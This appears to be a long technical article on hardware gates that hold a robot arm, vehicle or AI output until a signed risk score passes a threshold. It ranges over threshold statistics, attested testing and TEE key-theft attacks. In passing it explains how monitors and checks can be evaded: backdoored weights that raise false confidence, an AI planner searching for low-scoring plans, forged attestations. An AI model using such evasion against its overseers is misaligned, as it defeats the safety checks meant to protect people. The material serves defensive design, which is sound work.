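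The version number protects against rollback, the restoration of an old value. If the owner used a threshold of 0.10 during the first week of trials, the record with that value still has a valid signature years later. The gate therefore saves the highest version it has accepted and rejects anything lower. An owner who wants the old value back signs it again with a higher version number.

Different changes can require different signatures. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest that updates to monitoring hardware on AI chips should need approval from enough members of a group named in advance, and that the required group can depend on the type of update. For the arm, either the factory owner or the safety inspector could lower the threshold alone, but raising it would need both signatures. Changing the list of signatories should also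 need both, because otherwise one of them could remove the other.

A version number doesn't help if malware blocks the message that lowers the threshold. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy for the same monitoring hardware, in which a chip stops working if it has not installed an update for, say, three months. A threshold record could likewise have an expiry date. The gate would then need a clock that the host cannot set, and the arm would stop if somebody forgot to renew the record.

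### Limits on repeated attempts

Suppose a person is in the cell and the score still falls below the threshold in one frame out of 1,000. If the controller retries after every refusal, ten times a second, it makes 600 attempts in a minute. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 45% (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰). With a limit of three attempts, it is 0.3%. Both figures are approximate because errors in successive frames are usually related. An ordinary retry loop can produce these repeated attempts without any malicious intent.

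The gate must save the count before it requests a score, so that switching off the power does not restore an attempt. It should not reset the count after each successful release, because if it did, a controller could alternate between a harmless one-centimetre movement, which resets the count, and attempts to get a dangerous movement approved. An hourly limit, or a reset that only the operator can make, prevents this.

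Hiding the score from the software that proposes the actions also helps. The score program can encrypt its statement so that only the gate can read it, and the gate then reports to the host only whether it released the arm. An attacker who saw the score fall from 0.30 to 0.20 would know that the last change helped, but would learn much less from each attempt if the only result shown were "hold".

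A strict limit lets malware stop the arm by using up the attempts. This is usually acceptable for a work cell, since malware on the controller can stop the arm anyway by sending nothing. The builder can still reserve the loudest alarm for repeated failures. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, by the engineer nvdungx, summarises the guidelines for electronic accelerator systems in cars. They distinguish an assumed defect from one that several readings have confirmed, and require a suitable reaction to each. Under a similar rule, the arm would hold after the first high score and call the operator after the third.

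### When holding is not safe

The procedure treats a missing or late score like a high one. This is right for an arm that has not started moving, but cutting power to a moving arm may make its gripper drop a load. The builder can fit brakes that engage and a gripper that stays closed without power, or let the motors slow the arm under control before the gate cuts the supply.

Withholding every command from a fast-moving vehicle is dangerous. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 5 seconds and 75 metres to stop, and someone or something has to steer it the whole way. The car therefore needs a fallback that does not depend on the score, such as slowing down in its lane. The builder has to test this fallback as thoroughly as normal driving, since an attacker who can suppress scores can trigger it at any time, including when the car is in a tunnel or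 on a level crossing.

Older systems differ in the same way. *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems* (Chartier, 2007) describes the main safety measure on the Paris metro as stopping all trains and switching off the traction power. Stopping works there because the signalling also keeps following trains at a distance. The accelerator guidelines, by contrast, permit stopping the engine only if no other controllable reaction is available. nvdungx adds that autonomous driving increases the demand for systems that keep operating after a fault.

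### The gap between approval and movement

A score describes the cell at the moment of the picture, and people keep moving while the program computes. If R is the time from the picture to the release, L the duration of the release and B the time the arm needs to stop, a person walking at speed v can cover

distance = v × (R + L + B)

before the arm comes to rest. On the VECODI board, R is about 1.4 seconds. For the arm to move without interruption, L has to last until the next score, say 1.5 seconds. With 0.3 seconds for stopping and a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the distance is 5.1 metres. The camera would have to watch an area that extends 5 metres beyond the arm's reach. A program that needs only 50 milliseconds, with releases of 100 milliseconds, reduces the distance to 0.7 metres.

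A timer in the gate switches the motors off after time L unless a new valid score has arrived, because the end of a release must not depend on a message from the host. If the controller crashes during a movement, the arm still stops.

Malware can also replace the command during the gap, if the command stays in shared memory after the gate checks its hash and the motor drive reads it from there. To prevent this, the gate should copy the command first, check the copy and send that copy to the drive. A relative command, such as "turn 30 degrees to the left", can be safe from one starting position and dangerous from another, so the hash should also cover the starting position. The gate should compare that position with the readings from the arm's position sensors.

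### Closing every other route

A gate protects people only if the arm cannot move unless the gate enables its motors. Besides the main controller, a robot may take commands from a hand-held programming unit, a service laptop or a second controller on the same cable. The builder can cover all of these with one gate at the last point they share, the power supply or enable input of the motors. Maintenance staff sometimes have to move the arm with somebody in the cell, so the robot needs a separate mode with its own protection, such as very low speed and a switch that the technician has to keep pressed.

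For digital actions, the gate must control something the action requires, as it does with a motor's power supply. If an AI system makes payments, the gate can hold the only key whose signature the bank accepts. If the host has a backup of that key, it can sign payments without the gate. If the risk is that text or data leaves a server, the gate has to be the server's only connection to the network, so the builder must also remove the wireless adapter and the remote-maintenance port.

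Attestation cannot replace this step. As Petrie and Aarne point out, running approved software in a TEE makes its records harder to falsify, but doesn't stop the owner from running other software without any checks.

Switches also wear out. A relay's contacts can weld together, and the motors then stay on regardless of the gate's output. The accelerator guidelines therefore require a test of the redundant shut-off paths in every driving cycle, which lasts from starting the engine to stopping it. The arm's gate could switch off each path in turn every morning and confirm that the motors lose power.

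### The coded processor in railway signalling

Railway engineers built a gate of this kind in the 1980s. To run more trains on the crowded RER line A in Paris, they needed a computer to control speed and spacing, but an ordinary processor could make a mistake without anyone noticing. Their new system, SACEM, therefore used a coded processor. Chartier, who describes the coded processor in slides for the Paris transport operator RATP, calls SACEM the first safety-critical computing system in railways.

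Every value carries an arithmetic code through the whole computation. A simplified version stores a number x as

X = A·x + Bₓ + D

A is a fixed number, Bₓ is the signature of the variable x, and D is the date, a number that changes in every cycle. Let A = 97 and D = 5. The variable x has the value 3 and signature 11, and y has the value 4 and signature 20. The processor then stores X = 307 and Y = 413. To add x and y, it computes X + Y − D = 715. Dividing 715 by 97 gives the correct sum, 7, with a remainder of 36. The remainder has to equal the two signatures plus the date, which is 11 + 20 + 5 = 36.

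| Fault | Coded result | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 715 | 36 |
| The addition is wrong by one | 716 | 37 |
| The processor uses x twice | 609 | 27 |
| It subtracts instead of adding | −111 | 83 |
| It uses y from the previous cycle (D = 4) | 714 | 35 |

The checking device needs only A, the expected signature and the date. It does not have to repeat the calculation or have access to x and y. A random error has about one chance in 97 of leaving the right remainder, so a real system needs a much larger A. Further codes, which Chartier calls compensation and tracer, detect when a program takes the wrong branch.

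On the train, the check works as follows:

1. A special circuit encodes the inputs, such as speed and distance.
2. The microprocessor computes with the coded values and produces a signature that includes the date.
3. A small fail-safe device, the dynamic controller, compares this signature with a reference in permanent memory and checks the date against a fail-safe clock.
4. If both are right, a fail-safe power supply feeds the outputs. The system also reads the outputs back, to confirm that they match what the processor computed.
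5. If anything is wrong, the outputs lose their supply and the system goes into its restrictive state.

A separate tool calculates the reference signature from the source code in advance, so an error by the compiler, which translates the source into machine instructions, also causes a mismatch. Dollé's *Vital Software* (2006) reports the same for the version that Siemens uses in automatic subways. Chartier gives a theoretical failure rate of 10⁻¹² per hour for the coded processor alone. With the transmission between train and track, the rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous operation. Neither rate includes errors in the program's design.

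The arm's gate can adopt most of this arrangement: a complex computer, a small checker that withholds power by default, a date in every result and a comparison of the actual outputs with the intended ones. The code is less useful because it protects against accidental errors but not attackers. Anyone who has the numbers 97, 31 and 5 can write a valid code word for any sum without doing the calculation, so the gate needs a secret key, as in an HMAC or a signature.

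Neural networks are also awkward to encode. A network with integer weights has to scale and round its values after most layers, and halving an encoded value such as 715 leaves a number that is no longer a valid code word. The program would have to decode and re-encode the values at each of these steps, with additional checks. For the large matrix products between these steps, Freivalds' check serves the same purpose as encoding with less computation.

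A greater difference is in the program that the processor executes. According to Le Rail (2021), the coded processor ensures that the computer executes the source code correctly, while a second technique, the B method, protects the source code against design errors. Engineers write a mathematical specification and prove that each step from there to the finished code preserves it. For line 14 of the Paris metro, they completed all 27,800 required proofs and produced 86,000 lines of safe code. A typical requirement in Chartier's slides is that two trains must never cross the limits up to which each may travel. Nobody has a comparable formula for "this picture shows an empty cell", so tests have to replace the proof.

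### Three-level monitoring in engine control

Carmakers needed a cheaper solution for the electronic accelerator, in which a computer reads the pedal and opens the throttle. A fault could make the car accelerate by itself. Bosch's patents from this period, among them Bederna (2005), in *Method and device for monitoring a computing element in a motor vehicle*, describe programs on three levels:

- Level 1 controls the engine.
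- Level 2 monitors level 1 by comparing a permissible value with the actual one, for instance for the engine's power.
- Level 3 checks that level 2 is working. A separate monitoring chip sends the processor questions, the processor computes the answers with its monitoring programs, and the chip compares them with the expected answers.

Levels 1 and 2 run on the same processor, so a fault there could disable both the control and its monitor. The separate chip covers this case because it can cut off the engine's supply or limit its operation without the processor's help if an answer is wrong. The chip can stay small because it never calculates how the engine should run. Under the guidelines that nvdungx summarises, the monitor should be robust and simple, and could be a purpose-built chip.

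For the arm, a question could be a stored picture with a known score. The gate would send one of several hundred such pictures at random and compare the answer with the known score bit for bit, which requires an integer version of the model. This would detect damaged weights or a faulty processor. Bederna recommends running the tests about as often as the function itself, which would add 1.2 seconds to every decision on the VECODI board. His patent reduces the work by testing only selected calculation steps. The gate could similarly test one layer of the network at a time.

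Malware can easily pass these tests by forwarding each stored picture to the genuine model, returning the correct answer, and forging the score only for live frames. Questions and answers therefore complement an attestation but cannot replace it. They also don't detect a badly trained model, because the test expects the wrong answer that the model gives every time. Bederna describes a similar limit of his method, which finds only hardware faults. He leaves software errors for the developers to find through mutual checks and comparison with a simulation.

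Level 2 is the hardest to transfer because no program simple enough for monitoring can estimate whether a picture shows a person, whereas a simple program can estimate the permissible engine power from the pedal. Even for engines, Bederna found that monitoring became less precise as the number of functions grew. For example, if the control program learns the exact end positions of a worn pedal, the monitor has to allow for the largest possible wear and therefore tolerates larger errors. Level 2 is better used to limit the arm's speed and position, since checking the movement doesn't require assessing the picture a second time. Texas Instruments, in a safety manual for its microcontrollers, also considers the three-level concept suitable outside engine control, provided that it fits the new application's timing, environment and diagnostic options.

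### FlexHEG: a gate on the AI chip

An AI system on a server acts by sending data, so its gate has to sit on the data path. Two reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, one by Petrie and colleagues and the other by Petrie and Aarne, propose a device of this kind, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). Its main purpose is to let companies and states prove how they use AI chips, for instance that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation.

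The design puts the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small guarantee processor, whose design is open for inspection. The processor checks compliance with the agreed rules and signs certificates. It can also enforce the rules if it controls an interlock, a component through which all data and instructions enter and leave the enclosure. A language model's reply could then leave only after the processor had accepted the reply's score.

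The interlock does not depend on how the AI chip works inside, which makes it easier to use with different chips. The score program would still need an attestation or a check such as Slalom's. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the guarantee processor fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing blocks on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, so that it could check samples.

Where the interlock can go depends on how fast data moves at each point. On NVIDIA's H100, about 3 terabytes per second pass between the chip and its memory, 900 gigabytes per second over the links to neighbouring chips, and 128 gigabytes per second over the connection towards the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power respectively. They favour replacing the network card, because it already lies on the main path out of the server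 and other manufacturers can supply it. This position is sufficient for a gate on chat replies, as long as data has no other way out of the server.

Whoever controls the guarantee processor can also stop the chip. One safeguard against hidden faults considered in the report is to use three processors from different manufacturers that decide by majority vote. A single manipulated processor could then neither approve nor block an action on its own, whereas it could block every action if all three had to agree.

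In April 2025, flexHEG was still mostly a design. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power consumption from outside, which can help identify the type of workload but cannot withhold an output. They wanted devices ready for large data centres by 2027. They estimated that building the functions into new AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from when the manufacturer starts serious work until the new chips displace the old ones. Add-on devices such as a modified network card could arrive sooner. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure and enforce simpler rules. Comparing a score with a threshold is among the simplest rules such a device could enforce, so an early version might be enough if its enclosure can withstand the expected attacker.

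## Setting the threshold and testing the score

A gate can check every signature, nonce and hash correctly and still release a dangerous action because the score was wrong. Proof-of-Guardrail attests that a safety filter ran before a chatbot replied. Jin and colleagues measured the error rates of the two filters they used, which give an idea of how often such failures can happen.

| Filter | Looks for | Bad cases it let through | Good cases it flagged |
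|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe chat content | 46% | 11% |
| Loki | False factual claims | 19% | 39% |

Llama Guard found 54% of the unsafe cases, and the rest would have passed with a valid proof that the filter had run. Jin and colleagues therefore write that such a proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". They add that the filter must be open source so that users can check its measurement, but that a malicious developer can use the same source code to find harmful replies that the filter accepts.

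A buyer comparing filters should ask for both error rates in the table. Suppliers often quote precision instead, the share of flagged cases that are unsafe, but precision depends on how common unsafe cases are. Llama Guard's precision was 59% on a test set where the published rates imply that about 23% of cases were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe, the same error rates would give a precision of about 5%.

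### A threshold from 499 unsafe cases

A builder can run the score program on cases with known answers and choose a threshold that makes dangerous releases rare. For the arm, the score can be one minus the probability of "empty", whatever the model's answer. A frame that shows a person should then score high. If such a frame scores below the threshold, the arm starts when it should not.

Suppose the builder collects 499 frames, each with a person in the cell, and sorts their scores. The lowest are

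0.012, 0.019, 0.027, 0.034, 0.041, 0.046, 0.058, …

If the builder will accept a release in 1% of unsafe cases, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score, 0.041. The threshold of 0.05 from the earlier examples would be too high, since six of the 499 frames score below it. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. A new frame with a person in it comes about in the same way as the 499 test frames, so nothing distinguishes it from them in advance.
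2. If the builder sorts all 500 scores together, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 500 places.
3. The new score is below the threshold only if at most four of the test scores are below it, so it has to be in one of the first five places.
4. The probability of this is 5/500, or 1%. Ties can only lower it, because the gate holds the arm when the score equals the threshold.

For n unsafe cases and a tolerated release rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest unsafe score, where

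k = α(n + 1), rounded down

Statisticians call this family of methods conformal prediction. It makes no assumptions about the model, so it works even if the scores do not match real probabilities. A 1% rate requires at least 99 unsafe cases, because with fewer, k is zero and the data cannot be used to set a threshold. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases, and one in a million requires 999,999. These tests therefore cannot establish the very low failure rates that engineers demand of a safety function, which is another reason to keep the switch on the fence door.

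The 1% is also an average over all the test sets that the builder might have collected. The builder has only one, and its fifth-lowest score may happen to be too high. The chance that the true release rate exceeds some value p is

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. With n = 499 and k = 5, the chance that the true rate is above 1% is 44%, and the chance that it is above 2% is about 3%. A builder who wants to be more certain can use the second-lowest score, 0.019. The true rate is then above 1% with a probability of only 4%.

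The test has to run the score program in its final form and include retries. If the gate allows three attempts per movement, each test case should consist of three successive frames, and its score should be the lowest of the three frames' scores.

### The cost in safe actions

A lower threshold also holds more safe actions. The example's builder can measure this with a second set of frames, which show an empty cell. The figures for 2,000 such frames might look like this:

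| Threshold | Unsafe frames released, of 499 | Safe frames held, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 6 | 200 (10%) |
| 0.041 | 4 | 300 (15%) |
| 0.019 | 1 | 700 (35%) |

For an arm that starts three times a minute, holding 15% of safe starts causes 27 stoppages an hour, and holding 35% causes 63. Operators who have to clear a stoppage every minute will look for a way to bypass the gate. If no threshold gives both an acceptable release rate and an acceptable number of stoppages, the builder needs a better model or another sensor.

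### When the 1% no longer holds

The release rate applies to frames with a person in them, so the number of accidents also depends on how often people are in the cell. Suppose the arm asks to start 4,320 times a day and somebody is in the cell for one request in 1,000. A 1% release rate leads to one dangerous start about every 23 days. If a new shift pattern puts somebody there for one request in 50, there is a dangerous start almost every day, although the model and threshold are the same.

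The reasoning above fails if new frames differ from the test frames. A new lamp, dust on the lens or taller pallets can move all the scores while the attestation stays valid. The builder can watch for this without knowing the right answers by tracking the share of starts the gate holds. If that share has been 15% and suddenly becomes 5% or 30%, something has changed, and the threshold needs a new test.

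Near-duplicates cause the same problem. If the 499 frames come from one minute of video, they show one person in one set of clothes and count for little more than a single case. The builder should take one frame from each of many separate occasions, with different people, postures and times of day.

The average miss rate can also be acceptable while the rate for one group is dangerously high. If 5% of the people who enter the cell wear grey overalls and the model misses them 20% of the time, those misses alone account for the whole 1%. The builder can set a threshold for each group and use the lowest, but then needs at least 99 cases from every group.

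The rate also does not hold for selected inputs. If an AI planner searches for low scores, it has to try only 100 unrelated unsafe plans for a 63% chance that at least one passes. A developer can unintentionally cause a similar problem by testing 20 versions of the model on the same 499 frames and keeping the best one. This favours a version that happens to suit those frames, so the final threshold needs to be set on fresh frames.

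### Calibration error

Some builders set the threshold at 0.05 because they are willing to accept a 5% risk of error. This works only if the model is calibrated, so that its answers are right 95% of the time when its confidence is 0.95. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, for instance 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, and calculates

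ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose 800 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.98 and 98% of them are right. The other 200 have an average confidence of 0.88, but only 73% are right. The error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03.

A score can have a low ECE and still be useless for a gate. A model that gives every frame a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, yet its scores cannot separate the dangerous frames from the others. ECE also penalizes underconfidence and overconfidence equally, although only overconfidence is dangerous for the arm. A builder can therefore look only at the bins that lead to a release and count those where confidence exceeds accuracy.

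### Weights built to give a false score

Someone can also miscalibrate a network on purpose. Rabanser and colleagues shift a network's confidence in a chosen region of inputs by adding neurons that detect whether selected features lie between chosen bounds. If all of them do, the neurons add a fixed amount to the network's raw value for one or more classes before it converts the raw values into probabilities. Otherwise they add zero.

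A dishonest supplier could build a backdoor for the arm in this way, by raising the value for "empty" whenever a certain pattern appears in the frame. A proof of correct inference would not reveal the backdoor, so the gate's owner has to test what the weights do as well as prove which weights ran.

The construction becomes laborious if the owner wants fine control, so Rabanser and colleagues also developed a practical attack called Mirage. It trains a finished network further, with a different goal inside the chosen region. There, the network should give the right class a probability of

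ε + (1 − ε)/C

and every other class (1 − ε)/C, where C is the number of classes and ε sets how much confidence remains. The right class stays slightly ahead, so the answer does not change.

One test used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs. The network had to sort them into 20 groups, such as trees and flowers, and the attack targeted willows. With ε = 0.15, the target probabilities for willow photographs were 0.19 for "tree" and 0.04 for each other group.

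| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all photographs | 83.98% | 83.92% |
| Accuracy on willows | 91.98% | 92.15% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.066 | 0.182 |

An accuracy test would not have detected the attack, but the calibration error almost tripled. The willows can account for at most 0.02 of that increase, because they made up only 1% of the test photographs and moving one photograph to another bin changes the ECE by at most 2/N. Most of the increase must have another source, perhaps that the further training also changed the confidence assigned to other photographs. An attacker who avoided this side effect would be harder to detect from the average.

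A weaker attack was also harder to detect. With ε = 0.8, the target confidence was 0.81 and the ECE rose only to 0.068. Such a small shift is of little use to a lender who wants to turn certain applicants away, but it may be enough for an attacker to defeat a gate, since raising "empty" from 0.94 to 0.96 takes a frame past a threshold of 0.05.

### Why false confidence is harder to see

Mirage lowers confidence, which only makes the arm stop. The danger is confidence that is too high, which an audit is less likely to detect.

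A photograph whose confidence has dropped to 0.19 lands in a bin with few others, where it stands out. In the CIFAR-100 test, confidence and accuracy in that bin differed by 0.58. A frame with raised confidence is harder to spot because it lands in the top bin, among thousands of frames whose high confidence is genuine. Suppose a test has 7,000 frames in that bin, with a confidence of 0.99 and 99% of them right. The model also wrongly calls 100 frames with people in them "empty", but with a confidence of 0.90, so the gate holds the arm. A dishonest supplier now raises the confidence of these 100 frames to 0.99. The model's overall accuracy does not change, because those answers were already wrong, and accuracy in the top bin falls only from 99% to 97.6%. The resulting gap of 0.014 between confidence and accuracy in that bin is within the 0.01 to 0.03 range that Rabanser and colleagues mention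 as a possible tolerance for the ECE.

The threshold test described earlier would expose this attack if the test set included the 100 frames. The test counts releases only among unsafe cases, so thousands of correct answers about empty cells cannot dilute the errors. A safety gate therefore needs this test even if the model has passed a calibration audit.

### The Confidential Guardian audit

The audit that Rabanser and colleagues propose, Confidential Guardian, lets an outsider check calibration without access to the weights:

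1. The auditor supplies test cases with known answers, the number of bins and the largest permitted error, α.
2. The model's owner commits to the weights and proves, with a zero-knowledge proof, what the model answers in each case and how confident it is.
3. The owner proves which bin each answer belongs in, and adds up the confidence and the number of right answers per bin.
4. The owner proves whether the error is within α in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

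Checking each bin is stricter than checking the average. Choosing α is still difficult, because even unmanipulated models are never perfectly calibrated. The CIFAR-100 model had an ECE of 0.066 before the attack, even though its developers had already corrected its confidence with a standard method. A failed audit is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove manipulation.

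The test cases have to come from the affected region. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of these cases from the test set, the attack became harder to detect. This seriously limits the arm's owner, who does not know which region a dishonest supplier would choose. If the trigger is a yellow cone, a test without yellow cones will not detect the attack. The owner can improve the odds of detection by photographing everything likely to appear in the cell and not sharing the pictures with the supplier.

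The proofs are affordable only for small models.

| Model | Time per test case | Data exchanged per test case |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, artificial data with two features | 0.033 s | 0.44 MB |
| Credit risk | 0.42 s | 2.8 MB |
| Income | 0.73 s | 4.8 MB |
| Age from a photograph of a face | 333 s (estimate) | 1.27 GB (estimate) |

At 333 seconds each, the 4,741 faces in that test set would take 18 days and require 6 terabytes of data. A test with 499 frames would take 46 hours, which an owner might accept once per model version. These times come from a laptop that ran both the prover and the verifier, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest spreading the work over several machines.

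### How well uncertainty reveals a language model's errors

A gate on a language model usually uses the model's uncertainty to detect false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) lists two types of score besides probabilities, entropy and the consistency of repeated answers. One is based on signs of uncertainty in the network's internal values, and the other is the model's judgment of its own answer.

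Scores based on a model's certainty catch some errors. *HACK* (2025) cites studies in which models that declined to answer when uncertain made fewer false statements and lost few correct ones. But it also examines errors that a model makes with high certainty, sometimes even when it is capable of answering correctly. A gate based only on certainty releases these errors, and a stricter threshold does not help if the model is as certain of them as of its best answers.

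*Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2026) reports that established methods also have marked deficiencies when somebody phrases questions unusually or tries to mislead the model, and work well mainly for conventional questions and answers. The paper's own method, tested on four models for texts that contain several facts, raised the AUC by 0.1 to 0.2 on average over the best existing method. Here the AUC is the chance that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

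That is a considerable improvement, but the AUC is a poor guide to how a score will perform in a gate. Suppose 90% of a model's wrong answers score higher than all its right ones, and the other 10% are confident errors that score lower than all its right ones. The AUC is high, at 0.9, but to release no more than 1% of the wrong answers, the threshold would have to be so low that the gate held every right answer. A builder should therefore measure how many right answers the gate releases at the tolerated error rate, on the kind of question the system will receive.

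Detecting a model's confident errors requires evidence from outside the model. Loki, for instance, extracts the claims from an answer and searches the web for support. In Jin and colleagues' test, it found 81% of the false claims but also flagged many true ones, and it is slow.

### Attesting the test itself

A supplier who reports a release rate of 1% could have invented the figure or measured it on another model. Attested evaluation prevents this by running the test in a TEE. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, presented such a system for small classifiers. For an accuracy test, the hardware in effect signs

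Sign(hash of the model ‖ hash of the test data ‖ accuracy)

The TEE's measurement covers the program that calculates the accuracy. The same system can attest fairness (whether results differ between groups of people) and robustness (accuracy on inputs altered to mislead the model). The TEE generates the altered inputs itself, so the supplier cannot substitute easier ones.

For a gate, the most useful result would be the release rate at the actual threshold. A builder could write a program that counts the unsafe cases with scores below T and have the hardware sign

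E = Sign(hash of the score program ‖ hash of the unsafe cases ‖ T ‖ number released)

Duddu and colleagues also describe how to link a test to live decisions. The attestation of each decision contains a hash of the model. If this hash matches the one in the test result, the verifier can conclude that the tested model made the decision. The gate could likewise accept a new threshold record only if it comes with a valid E for the same score program and the same T.

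The supplier may want to keep the weights secret, while the auditor wants to keep the test cases secret so that nobody can train a model on them. *Attestable Audits* describes a protocol that keeps both secret. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test, then the supplier sends the encrypted weights to the TEE and the auditor sends the encrypted test cases. The TEE runs the test and publishes only the signed result, in a public log. A user who later queries the model receives an attestation that links the answer to this result.

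The prototype was slow because its TEE could not use a GPU. It processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without protection and $0.12 on the GPU. The paper quotes an overhead of 21.7 times, but this compares the unprotected processor cores with the GPU. The protected test cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

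The prototype also had to test a model with four-bit weights. This version correctly answered 51.4% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version, which ran on a GPU and had room for longer inputs. *Attestable Audits* allows a supplier to test the four-bit version as an approximation and deploy the full model. That may be acceptable for a general benchmark, but a threshold depends on the few lowest scores among the unsafe cases, and changing the precision of the weights can easily reorder them.

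TEEs with a protected GPU avoid most of the slowdown. *PAL*M* ran MMLU on three language models with an Intel TDX processor and an NVIDIA H100. Hashing the model and data and producing the attestations added 0.9% to 2.5% to the test's running time in the same TEE. For Llama-3.1-8B, the time rose from 7.73 to 7.93 minutes. The signed statement also covers the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and the state of the GPU.

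If the test data do not fit in protected memory, they have to stay on a disk that the supplier could alter during the test. In that case, *PAL*M* hashes each record together with its position in the data as the program reads it, and combines the hashes in a way that does not depend on the order of reading. This raised the overhead to between 7.7% and 11.2%. The arm's builder can avoid this extra overhead because a few thousand frames fit easily in memory.

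### What the choice of test can hide

An attested result does not show whether the test frames resemble the real cell or whether somebody labelled a frame with a hidden technician as "empty". Duddu and colleagues therefore rely on a separate certificate, in which an organisation the verifier trusts confirms that the data suit the purpose. Somebody has to look at the frames before the organisation signs the certificate.

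A supplier can also run many tests, each with a genuine attestation, and publish only the best result. Suppose a model releases 2% of unsafe cases, twice the permitted rate. In a test with 499 such cases, it would release four or fewer about 3% of the time and appear to be within the limit. With 20 different test sets, the chance of at least one such result is 44%.

The inspector can prevent this by choosing the test set and issuing a nonce for a single run. The public log should record the test when it starts, so that a missing result is as visible as a bad one. Keeping the cases secret also stops the supplier from adapting the model to them at first, but each result reveals a little about them. A supplier who may submit a new version every week can gradually fit the model to the cases, so the inspector needs to replace them from time to time.

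## How the hardware guarantee can fail and what limits the damage

A signed score is evidence only while nobody outside the trusted hardware can use the signing key. In autumn 2025, two research groups published three attacks that undermine this condition: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three need physical access to the server, because the attacker has to fit a device between the processor and its memory.

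### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

WireTap and Battering RAM work on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extends WireTap to DDR5, which newer servers use. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) links the two older attacks to third-generation Xeon server processors, and the TEE.fail attack to the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6.

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that the equipment cost under $1,000 and used second-hand parts that a hobbyist could buy. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at a blockchain company that uses TEEs, reports that the WireTap attack takes under 45 minutes and the TEE.fail attack about 15.

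Chuang and colleagues obtained attestation keys from Intel machines that had every security update and Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". With a stolen key, they could sign statements about programs that had never run in a TEE. One forged statement contained nonsensical measurements and still passed as UpToDate. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest servers. In their summary, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the researchers claim to have obtained attestation keys only in "some cases".

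Chuang and colleagues also bypassed GPU protection without attacking the GPU itself. They combined a forged processor attestation with a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer, and their workloads passed NVIDIA's check while running without any TEE. A scoring server running a modified camera model could pass the same way.

No fix exists for the affected processors. The weakness is in the circuit that encrypts memory, and Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change it, so a builder who buys one of these servers can expect the weakness to last as long as the machine. When TEEs moved from PCs to servers, the designers gave up some of the earlier protection to increase encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

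### What a stolen key does to the gate

Suppose a thief has an attestation key and wants the arm to start while a technician is in the cell. When the gate sends its nonce, the thief writes "empty, 0.03", adds the approved measurement and signs the statement. The statement passes every check, so the gate starts the arm although no model has processed the frame.

The damage from a stolen key depends on which keys the verifier accepts. If it accepts any chip with a valid certificate from the manufacturer, a thief can buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and use it against every gate that accepts such chips. If it accepts only the arm's own controller, an option in RFC 9334, the server's key is useless, and the thief has to open the controller in the factory to extract its key.

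A gate that checks one attestation at startup and then relies on a session key is also vulnerable to theft of that key. Chuang and colleagues took a private key from a running program's protected memory without needing the machine's attestation key. Someone who copies the arm's session key this way can authenticate false scores until the key expires.

Forged statements also look genuine in the log. An inspector can expose them by rerunning the approved model on the logged frames, but only if the camera signed each frame together with the nonce.

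### What the vendors promise

Intel's announcement says TEE.fail does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position for SEV-SNP and says AMD plans no mitigation.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the design distrusts the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, but trusts whoever houses the hardware not to attack it physically. In a cloud, the same company usually runs the hypervisor and houses the hardware. Asad and colleagues therefore think the new attacks confirm the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model.

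That is a defensible position for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider, whose guards and access controls keep strangers away from the machines. It does not help an inspector who wants to restrain the arm's owner, since the owner holds the key to the cabinet. Chuang and colleagues similarly object that many applications use TEEs because they do not want to trust the operator, yet the TEEs rely on the operator for physical security.

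Vendors sometimes address flaws that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that requires physical access and falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model, but AMD supplied updates. Asad and colleagues mention another example, a check at startup for a different kind of memory manipulation. An assessor therefore has to look up each attack separately.

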